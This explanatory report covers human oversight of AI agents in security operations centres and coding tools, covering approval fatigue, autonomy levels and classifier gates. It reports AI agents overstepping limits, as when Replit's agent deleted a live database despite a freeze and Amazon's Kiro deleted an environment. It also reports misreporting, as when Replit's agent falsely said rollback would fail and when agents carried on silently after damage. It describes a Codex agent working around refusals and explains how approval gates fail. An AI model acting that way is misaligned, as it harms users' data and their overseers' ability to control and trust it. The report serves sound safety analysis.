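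*Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating an AI agent as an apprentice, with analysts asking it for evidence and correcting its mistakes. Several of these researchers also worked on the university study. The approach depends on analysts continuing to ask for evidence even after the agent has usually been right for months.

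### Why practitioners worry about over-reliance

Many practitioners doubt that this vigilance lasts. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 analysts, security engineers, managers and red teamers (who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses) from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All had experience with language models, and most worked in Western Europe.

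The researchers asked participants to rate the likelihood and impact of five risks: hallucination, in which a model produces false information; over-reliance, which is close to automation bias; bias; declining performance over time; and leaks of sensitive data. In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance highest, above hallucination, mainly because it could let attacks through. One security chief described the change as going "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

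The two risks are connected, since a hallucination is much less dangerous if an analyst catches it. One SOC manager described how that check could disappear: people find that a model works in daily life, skip one review because it is easier, and then skip more. In this account, no one deliberately hands the decision to the model. A few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output.

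Participants also blamed time pressure, fatigue and feeling less responsible for decisions shared with an AI. They thought less experienced analysts were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion, and some argued that only experts can reliably spot the errors. This is awkward for SOCs because language models are often said to help junior staff most. Many participants wanted to see a model's reasoning and sources, but one engineer had found that a model could produce a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer.

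A majority of participants wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This makes sense for any single alert, but across thousands of alerts it gives already tired analysts more false alarms to review, and participants named fatigue as one cause of over-reliance. A SOC that adopts this policy has to limit escalations to the number its analysts can read carefully.

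These are opinions, and the interviews did not measure how often over-reliance occurs. The researchers also supplied the five risks that participants ranked, so participants might not have thought of over-reliance first on their own. Still, participants had little reason to exaggerate their own failure to check, and Thurner and colleagues note that they may have overstated how thoroughly they validate output.

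### Which response actions wait for approval

Practitioners disagreed about letting AI respond to attacks. One analyst considered automated actions too risky. Another thought delay was worse, since an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The disagreement is partly about how easily an action can be reversed.

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, adapted from a standard for self-driving vehicles.

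| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts do everything by hand | An analyst reads raw logs and isolates a computer |
| 1 | AI recommends, and an analyst decides | An analyst approves a suggested password reset |
| 2 | AI handles routine steps but waits for approval of critical ones | AI isolates an infected laptop but asks before isolating a critical server |
| 3 | AI acts within set limits, and analysts handle exceptions | AI deletes phishing emails and blocks malicious addresses |
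| 4 | AI runs the response, and analysts audit it | AI contains a ransomware attack and starts the recovery |

Mohsin and colleagues also offer a formula for choosing a level:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here A is autonomy, C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is trust in the AI, each on a scale from 0 to 1. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on complexity and risk. Human involvement is 1 − A. Trust is a weighted average of the AI's explainability, past performance and certainty.

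Suppose the two weights are 0.5 each, and that isolating a critical server has a complexity of 0.4 and a risk of 0.9. With trust at 0.2, autonomy is 1 − 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is Level 2, so the AI must ask. If trust rises to 0.6, autonomy becomes 0.74, which is Level 3, so the AI can act alone even though the server is just as important as before.

At full trust, the formula gives full autonomy whatever the risk, so it is a poor rule for irreversible actions. It also counts explainability toward trust, even though a wrong answer can come with a persuasive explanation. A SOC could use the levels without the formula by listing the actions and machines that always require approval, however well the AI has performed.

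*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) gives some idea of current practice. Kohgadai is a marketing director at Prophet Security, which sells an AI system for investigating alerts. The company surveyed 250 security leaders and practitioners, 40% of whom ran AI in their SOC. The figures on review and autonomy appear to cover only those users, about 100 people.

Of these, 57% required a person to review every AI verdict before closing the case, 40% had senior analysts check a sample, 19% relied on accuracy figures from the vendor, and 5% had no formal process. Respondents could report more than one type of check.

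The survey asked separately about response actions. Of the respondents, 13% restricted the AI to read-only triage, and 44% let it recommend actions but required a person to carry them out. Another 30% let it carry out low-risk actions by itself, and 13% also allowed medium-risk ones. None gave it full autonomy. Kohgadai does not specify which actions counted as low-risk, so companies could have classified the same action, such as isolating a laptop, differently.

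The 57% figure also doesn't measure how closely people look. The median organisation in the survey received about 100 alerts a day, so spending five minutes on each verdict would take one analyst more than eight hours. At 500 alerts a day, which 27% of organisations reach or exceed, it would take more than 40 hours. A thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average, so even a five-minute review can repeat only a small part of it.

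Only 30% of AI users reported that the AI agreed with experienced analysts at least 90% of the time, and another 66% put agreement between 50% and 89%. The analyst must be wrong in some of these disagreements, but a reviewer who almost never overrules such a system is probably not reviewing it properly.

### Testing whether analysts catch wrong verdicts

None of these studies gave security analysts deliberately wrong AI verdicts and counted how many they corrected. The data-labelling experiment described earlier tested how people respond to wrong AI suggestions, but labelling data is a different job from investigating a possible break-in. Hahn and colleagues describe a related test with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automated summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts produced with AI help could be more readable and consistent.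 Hahn and colleagues assess the quality of the summaries but don't report what share of the errors analysts caught.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, used a simulation to study how the display of an AI's confidence might affect analysts. They start from the cost of each error. If p is the probability that an alert is malicious, closing it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed attack. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Escalation is therefore the better choice when

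p ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, an analyst should escalate an alert when the probability of an attack is above 1/11, or about 9%, even if the alert is probably harmless. Canale's rule, which lets a model close an alert only with at least 90% confidence, comes close to this threshold if the stated confidence is accurate.

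In Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation, misleading confidence displays led to more missed attacks, but no analysts took part. The researchers represented a misled analyst as a rule that escalated alerts only at 70% or above, compared with 50% in the baseline. Raising the threshold cannot reduce the number of missed attacks, so the result follows largely from the assumption. Real analysts might ignore the number or look at the logs. The paper includes a plan for a later study with people.

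Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, some with a language model's help and some without. The researchers would vary what the model shows, such as its reasoning, its sources or a confidence score, to find out what encourages or reduces over-reliance.

To measure how often analysts catch the AI's mistakes, the experiment would need alerts with known answers and a mix of correct and wrong AI verdicts. The wrong verdicts should include both threats marked harmless and harmless alerts marked as threats, because an analyst who escalates everything would catch every threat marked harmless but waste a lot of time. Comparing the analysts' results with the model's own would show whether they improved on it.

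The share of wrong verdicts matters too. If a third are wrong, participants will soon learn to distrust the model, whereas an analyst in a SOC may see hundreds of correct verdicts before a wrong one. A realistic test would have to make errors rare, so it would need many analysts or long sessions to collect enough of them. A SOC could gather similar evidence over several months by planting a few wrong verdicts on staged alerts in its normal queue, as long as someone is ready to correct any that the analysts accept.

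## Changes to live systems without an enforced gate: Replit and Amazon

A coding agent with write access to a live system can do harm immediately, whereas a wrong verdict on an alert does harm only if an attacker exploits it. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. That December, according to the Financial Times, an Amazon coding agent called Kiro caused an outage when it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Both agents had permission to make these changes, and by these accounts no second person had to approve them.

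### How Replit's agent deleted a live database

Replit's customers describe an app in plain language, and an AI agent writes and runs the code. Many programmers call this vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for business-software executives, posted about the service as he tried it.

- 12 July 2025: Lemkin blogged about his experience with Replit, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).
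- The freeze: After days of building, Lemkin told the agent to stop making changes. SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. SFist (2025) quotes another instruction, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing."
- 18 July: Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the production database, the one that holds an app's live data. It contained records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.
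- The recovery: The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. He recovered the data manually, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- The following days: Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

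Lemkin instructed the agent to show every change before making it, but nothing enforced this review gate. The agent could still write to the database during the freeze. Its development work also used the same database as the live data, which SaaStr admits it had not realised. An enforced freeze would have withdrawn write permission until a person restored it, and SaaStr found that impossible on Replit at the time.

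Nobody outside the company can tell why the agent disregarded the freeze. It told Lemkin that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, but a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes two more general ways in which instructions fail, based on 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 56 of the reports, an agent had not followed an instruction. The agent ignored the instruction in 38 of these, and in 28 the software had shortened a long session and dropped the instruction from the text the model could see. Some reports involved both. A better model might fix the first problem but not the second, because it would no longer have the instruction.

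Lemkin had spent more than 100 hours on the project, so either explanation is possible. The Stack points out that he did not publish all his prompts, and doubts that a project built so quickly should be called "production". Whether it was a production system affects how much damage the deletion did, but the finding about the gate still holds because the agent was able to delete data that its user had told it to leave alone.

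Lemkin could have lost the data permanently if he had accepted the agent's false claim about rollback. Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that also reversed database changes, according to The Stack. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account. The verify-before-act rule therefore also applies after an accident. Before giving up on lost data, someone should check the documentation or the backups instead of asking the agent that deleted it.

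### What Replit enforces now

Replit's current documentation describes an enforced gate. The agent cannot modify the production database and can read its data only through a read-only copy. It can change the structure of the development database, such as by adding or removing a table, but those changes reach the production database only when the user publishes a new version. Replit then flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy of the production database, and applies them only after the user approves.

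The first restriction holds whatever the agent does. The approval at publishing depends on the user, who may have chosen Replit because they can't program. For example, if a change renames a table, the user has to confirm the rename when asked, or Replit drops the data. A user who answers the questions without reading them could lose data, although the preview gives them a chance to notice first.

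Older apps took longer to fix. Under Replit's previous system, a copied app, the original and the published versions of both all used the same database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost a year after Lemkin's accident.

Separate databases also don't enforce a freeze on code. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode because it let users keep talking to the agent without risking changes, but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. And separation fails if the agent can find a password for the live system, a problem that comes up later with PocketOS and Amazon Q.

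### Two accounts of the Kiro outage

Amazon's case involved professional engineers at a company with established review procedures. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, had an outage in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times published its account of the outage late on 19 February 2026, and Amazon disputed it the next day.

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What Kiro did | Decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | Neither confirmed nor denied this |
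| Effect | 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use to examine their costs | "Brief" interruption to that service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent act without the second person's approval that was normally required | User error, specifically a misconfigured role |
| Number of outages | At least two involving AI tools | One; the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

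The newspaper relied on anonymous employees, four of whom described the December outage. Three employees said the earlier outage involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon had direct access to the records, but it sells Kiro, which gave it a commercial reason to blame something else.

Amazon's statements about the second outage are hard to reconcile. The Financial Times quoted the company as saying that "in both instances, this was user error", and that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". The next day, Amazon denied that a second event had affected AWS at all. Both statements could be true if the second incident affected only an internal system, but Amazon did not explain this in its reply.

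The two accounts of the cause differ less than they appear to. Employees told the newspaper that AI tools received the same permissions as the engineer using them. Amazon said that the engineer in the December case had "broader permissions than expected". The role therefore made a destructive change possible and, if the employees are right, Kiro chose to make one. Amazon is correct that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage. But an engineer might hesitate to delete a live environment to fix a fault, so permissions that are safe enough for that engineer may not be safe for an agent that would delete it as a routine repair.

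Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing that would require comparing the number of mistakes per change with and without AI, and the company did not give those figures.

According to Amazon, Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action. An overly broad role does not explain why that prompt failed to stop the change. Either the engineer approved the change or no prompt appeared, and the remedies would differ. If the engineer approved it, the prompt may have been unclear or the engineer careless. If no prompt appeared, Amazon would need to find out who could turn prompts off.

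Amazon later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. This restores the two-person rule that employees said the engineers had skipped, but how much protection it gives depends on what the second person approves. Someone who approves an hour of access does not see the commands an agent will run during that hour. Requiring approval for each destructive command would let the reviewer check it before it runs, but would slow the work. Amazon did not specify which kind of approval it requires or whether software enforces it.

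Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, argued in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production anyway. The article also cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code scanner. In the survey, 96% did not trust AI-generated or AI-assisted code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

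### The sign-off rule that Amazon disputes

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app went down for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases or check prices. Amazon blamed an erroneous software deployment. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly meeting to discuss recent outages.

The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for that meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, and cited uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Treadwell also wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change.

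The Financial Times, which saw both versions, reported that someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts this and a CNBC report that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. The deletion could mean that Amazon wanted to hide an embarrassing finding, or that someone had checked the claim and found it wrong.

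Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the size of the outage to its own systems, which had let a user error spread further than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

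These accounts may partly concern different incidents. Amazon's reply covered a few outages from one week, while the note described a trend over months and did not specify which incidents the meeting would discuss. AI may therefore have been involved in one outage that week and have contributed to others earlier.

The reported wording also leaves it unclear whether the rule was new. In one copy of the Financial Times article, junior and mid-level engineers "require" sign-off, while in the version from Ars Technica (2026) they "will now require" it. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* treated the requirement as new and did not include Amazon's denial. The safest description is a reported rule that Amazon disputes.

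Such a rule might not have prevented the one incident that Amazon acknowledges. The engineer took advice from an AI tool, so a rule that applied only to AI-written code would not have covered the change. A broader rule for AI-assisted changes would have required the engineer to declare where the idea came from and the senior engineer to notice that the advice was out of date. The senior engineer may not have been able to tell that from the change alone. Requiring the AI tool to show the wiki page and its last revision date would address the error more directly.

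NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a wider 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them. If those reviews applied to every change, whether a person or AI wrote it, the reset would be consistent with Amazon's denial of a special rule for AI.

### Whether extra sign-off helped

There appear to be no public figures on whether Amazon had fewer outages after March or how much the extra reviews slowed its engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo to the company's software engineers published in October 2026, recommends judging engineers by long-term outcomes. It calls counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" measures, though it adds that measures of this kind have correlated well with the results that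 matter. The warning also applies to sign-off, because the number of approvals a senior engineer gives measures the gate's workload rather than how many faults it stops.

Amazon would need the number of serious incidents per thousand changes before and after the rule began, and the time from a finished change to its deployment, to judge the rule. A before-and-after comparison could still mislead, because companies tighten their rules after an unusually bad week, and the next weeks would probably be better even without a new rule. Comparing the 335 systems in the reset with similar systems outside it would be more convincing.

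The reviews would take up senior engineers' time. Suppose one of them supervises six people who each submit five AI-assisted changes a day. Spending ten minutes reviewing each change would take five hours a day. If AI tools doubled the number of changes, the senior engineer would have to spend the whole day reviewing, let changes wait, or read them less carefully.

### What 290 reports of file damage add

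The Replit and Amazon cases became famous, so they may not be typical. Zhong and colleagues collected their 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026. They took 205 from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing any harm.

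The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work. They assigned causes to the model, the user's review, and the harness (the program that carries out the model's commands), and a report could have more than one cause.

| Cause | Reports (of 290) |
|---|---|
| Harness: weak or badly fitting safeguards | 218 |
| Model: wrong actions, unfollowed instructions or obeying an attacker's text | 168 |
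| User review | 105 |
| – Automatic approval | 80 |
| – Uninformative approval prompt | 31 |

In the 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In the 31, the agent did ask, but the prompt showed a command instead of its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script, so a reviewer could read the prompt carefully and still approve a deletion.

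Harness failures show that even a gate in software can have gaps. In 77 reports, a restriction covered the agent's built-in tools but not the commands it could run, so an agent blocked from opening a file with the reading tool could display it with a system command. Filters that block specific commands have a similar weakness, because many different commands can delete a file. It is more reliable to restrict access to the file itself, as Replit now does with the production database.

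Among reports of harm or attacks where the outcome was known, 40% involved permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to reverse. In 68% of those where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so users often cannot rely on the agent to report a mistake.

But people chose to submit these reports, and nobody knows how many sessions ended without damage, so the counts are not rates. The 80 reports involving automatic approval are 28% of the total, but that share can't show whether automatic approval is more dangerous than answering prompts. Sessions with automatic approval would have produced reports at more than three times the rate of other sessions if they made up only 10% of all sessions, but at about a quarter of the rate if they made up 60%.

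The reports can't provide a catch rate either. A user who reads a prompt and refuses a deletion has little reason to report it, so the gate's successes are missing. Dramatic losses probably attract more reports than small ones, and some users never notice a leaked password. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appears in 97 reports and GitHub's Copilot in 28, but the difference could come from how many people use each product and where they complain. The collection can show how gates fail, but estimating how often they fail takes experiments, such as those in the next section on people approving commands.

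### Reviewing file changes before they become permanent

Zhong and colleagues used these failures to design YoloFS, which lets the user review a command's results rather than the command itself. The agent works on what looks like the normal file system, but YoloFS holds its changes separately until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can undo any damage on its own, but it cannot make the changes permanent. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS can make the agent wait for the user's permission before opening a sensitive file.

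The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the agent asked the user first in one task and let the damage happen in the other ten. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, the agent accepted the changes as normal, but YoloFS still held them for the user. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the success rate was about the same.

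The test used projects of 10 to 41 lines of code and a program in place of the user, so it does not show how many people would spot the three remaining problems in a long list of changes. YoloFS protects only files on the user's own computer, so it could not have held back a command to a remote database or a cloud environment. The service itself would have to stage or refuse such a change.

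## People approving an agent's commands one at a time

YoloFS holds an agent's changes for review after a command has run, but most coding agents wait for approval before running one. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found this kind of gate in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026. Software enforces the wait, but the gate stops only commands the user recognises as dangerous. One task can produce dozens of approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

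### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled study of how many dangerous commands people catch. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic also tested its classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action without asking the user, on the same commands.

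The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also published how many commands only one of the two blocked. The other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the reviewers and the classifier for every command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point higher than the classifier's catch rate alone, but 76 points higher than the reviewers' alone.

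If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, their catch rate suggests they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They caught only 6, perhaps because the commands that got past the classifier also looked less alarming to people.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat.

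### Reasons to doubt the 13.6%

Approval fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. The fall to 5% is also hard to interpret, because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Choosing the moment of the swap at random would have ruled this out, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

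The setting could have made testers more or less careful than usual. They were not working on their own systems and had nothing to lose, whereas a developer knows which folders matter and will have to repair any damage. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care, and a developer with a deadline may take less. With 1,053 testers, the sampling error is only about two points either way, a much smaller source of doubt than how well the setting matches real work.

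It is also unclear how well the testers could judge a command. Anthropic describes them as "professional testers" in its text but as developers in a chart caption. The company did not publish the commands, so outsiders cannot check how obvious the danger was. It also did not give a false-positive rate for this test.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Willison (2026), an independent developer, nevertheless accepted in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. Willison also pointed out that the classifier would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

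The exact rate would probably differ with other people or commands, but it would have to be several times higher for approval prompts to serve as the main protection against a destructive command.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That figure alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are harmless. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands. Usage data also can't show what share of dangerous commands users catch, because nobody has labelled each command as safe or dangerous.

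A comparison within the same product is more informative. Claude Code can also present a plan before starting work, and users reject 39% of these plans, so they evidently read them. That is 13 times the rejection rate for individual commands, but the ratio does not measure how much better people are at spotting danger in a plan, because they may reject a safe plan that solves the wrong problem.

A plan is easier to judge than a single command. It describes the work in ordinary language and comes at a natural pause, and the user knows best whether it matches what they wanted. A request to approve a command interrupts other work with a technical question, and the answer may depend on files the user has never opened.

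Developers' accounts fit this explanation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about what made them step in while an agent was working. The most common reason, which 65% chose, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% chose a risky or destructive command.

Wang and colleagues argue that people remain essential because a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out limits and preferences that no model can infer from the text. This is a good argument for having people approve plans, but it is less convincing for individual commands, because a person can know exactly what they want and still not notice that a script deletes their files.

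However, approving a plan cannot replace every later check. "Rebuild the project" may be a sensible plan even if the agent's build command would erase the source code. A user who approves the plan has agreed to the goal but probably hasn't considered every command the agent might use to reach it.

Many users have switched off some or all of the command prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. About half of active command-line users had also written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered anything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command. For these users, a dangerous command may run without review even though the tool has an approval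 step.

### How practitioners decide what to approve

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

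These are self-reports, and the researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, so the true share who read carefully could be lower. Many respondents also concentrated on one part of the request, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%), so even careful readers could miss that a familiar command would have an unfamiliar effect.

About three-quarters of practitioners scrutinized requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. Most would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or let it act as the system administrator (56.1%). Only 23.4% ruled out deletion altogether, perhaps because backups make many deletions recoverable.

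Access limits could enforce the firm refusals without prompts, so developers could focus on requests whose answer depends on the task. Salerno and colleagues also suggest that a prompt should state whether and how the user can undo the action.

They warn software makers against learning a user's preferences from past approvals. Someone who has allowed 50 similar commands may trust them, or may have stopped reading them. One participant, who had to deliver work within three hours, described not reading anything. A tool that treated such approvals as considered decisions could create a permanent rule from commands the user approved in a rush.

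A user who denies a request may object to that command alone, or to what it would achieve. An agent that finds another route is useful only in the first case. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues therefore want prompts to distinguish between rejecting an action and rejecting the whole approach.

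Developers who carefully review AI-written code don't seem to be more careful when approving an agent's actions. Wu and colleagues asked how often developers approved seven kinds of action without close review. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code, 61% often approved at least one kind this way, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. But developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in each file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

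Awareness training that warns people about incidents may not do much to reduce approval fatigue either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Knowing about incidents probably does not make people careless. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also see more prompts, although the gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents.

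### Yan's experiment with rules written in advance

If people tire of answering prompts, they could instead set permissions once, before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and personal data. The user's requests required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

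One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Rules written in advance |
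|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After Yan adjusted for the particular actions and their order, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan initially assigned people to the groups at random, but later recruited extra participants for the rules group only. The results were similar without them.

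The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, 199 triggered a prompt under an "ask" rule, and people approved 133 of those. Only 15 went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is less clear why this group approved so many of the prompts it saw. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so those who did see prompts may have been more willing to approve them. That cannot explain the whole result, since the group blocked less overreach even when automatic refusals count as blocks. Perhaps writing rules made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this.

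A rule that decides in advance needs no further attention from the user. A "never" rule for private data would have stopped both attempts to read it without blocking anything the tasks required, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category. In other categories, "never" could block required actions, since the assistant had to spend money on the requested airport ride, for example. Across all participants, "never" rules blocked 11 required actions. Narrower rules, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted recipients, might let people decide in advance more often.

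People did slightly better than automated review in Yan's experiment but far worse than the classifier in Anthropic's, mainly because the two automated systems had different powers. Anthropic's classifier could block a command. Yan's reviewer could only allow an action or ask the participant, and it asked about all seven kinds of overreach, so a person had approved every overreach action that went ahead in that group. If the reviewer had been able to block everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with 3 of the 11 required actions. The 53.9% therefore measures people's judgement of the actions the reviewer flagged, and is a poor measure of the reviewer's own judgement.

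The tasks also help explain why Yan's participants caught more than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "Read your recent bank transactions", saw only 18 actions, and met overreach in more than a third of them. Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command in a whole session. But users might sometimes welcome the overreach in Yan's study. In the group that approved each action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked it to. Excluding that action raises the group's catch rate to about 68%.

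### Why fewer and better-informed prompts may catch more

A person's attention is limited, so a prompt about a harmless action can make a later prompt about a dangerous one less effective. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with 125 proposed actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately difficult to judge. In the simulation, a program either allows an action or sends it to a reviewer, whose probability of catching a dangerous action is

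r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of requests the reviewer has handled and C is the number they can handle before tiring. When C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 70% at the 40th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

When the program sent all 125 actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though some went ahead without review. When it sent fewer than that, the dangerous actions it failed to send outweighed the benefit of a less tired reviewer. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by surrounding one malicious action with many harmless requests.

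No people took part, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The model also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers started at about 17%. That difference greatly affects how much a shorter queue can help.

Suppose an agent produces 200 approval prompts, and 10 dangerous commands are spread evenly among them. If a user catches 17% of the dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, they will stop 0.8 of the 10 on average. Now suppose a filter cuts the queue to 40 prompts but wrongly allows one of the dangerous commands. At 17%, the user will stop about 1.5 of the remaining nine, which is nearly twice as many, but most of the dangerous commands still get through. Users may become more alert when dangerous commands are more common in the queue, but the prompts probably also have to improve.

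An approval prompt may show a command but not its effect, as in the reports of file damage. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a common command that may delete only temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another.

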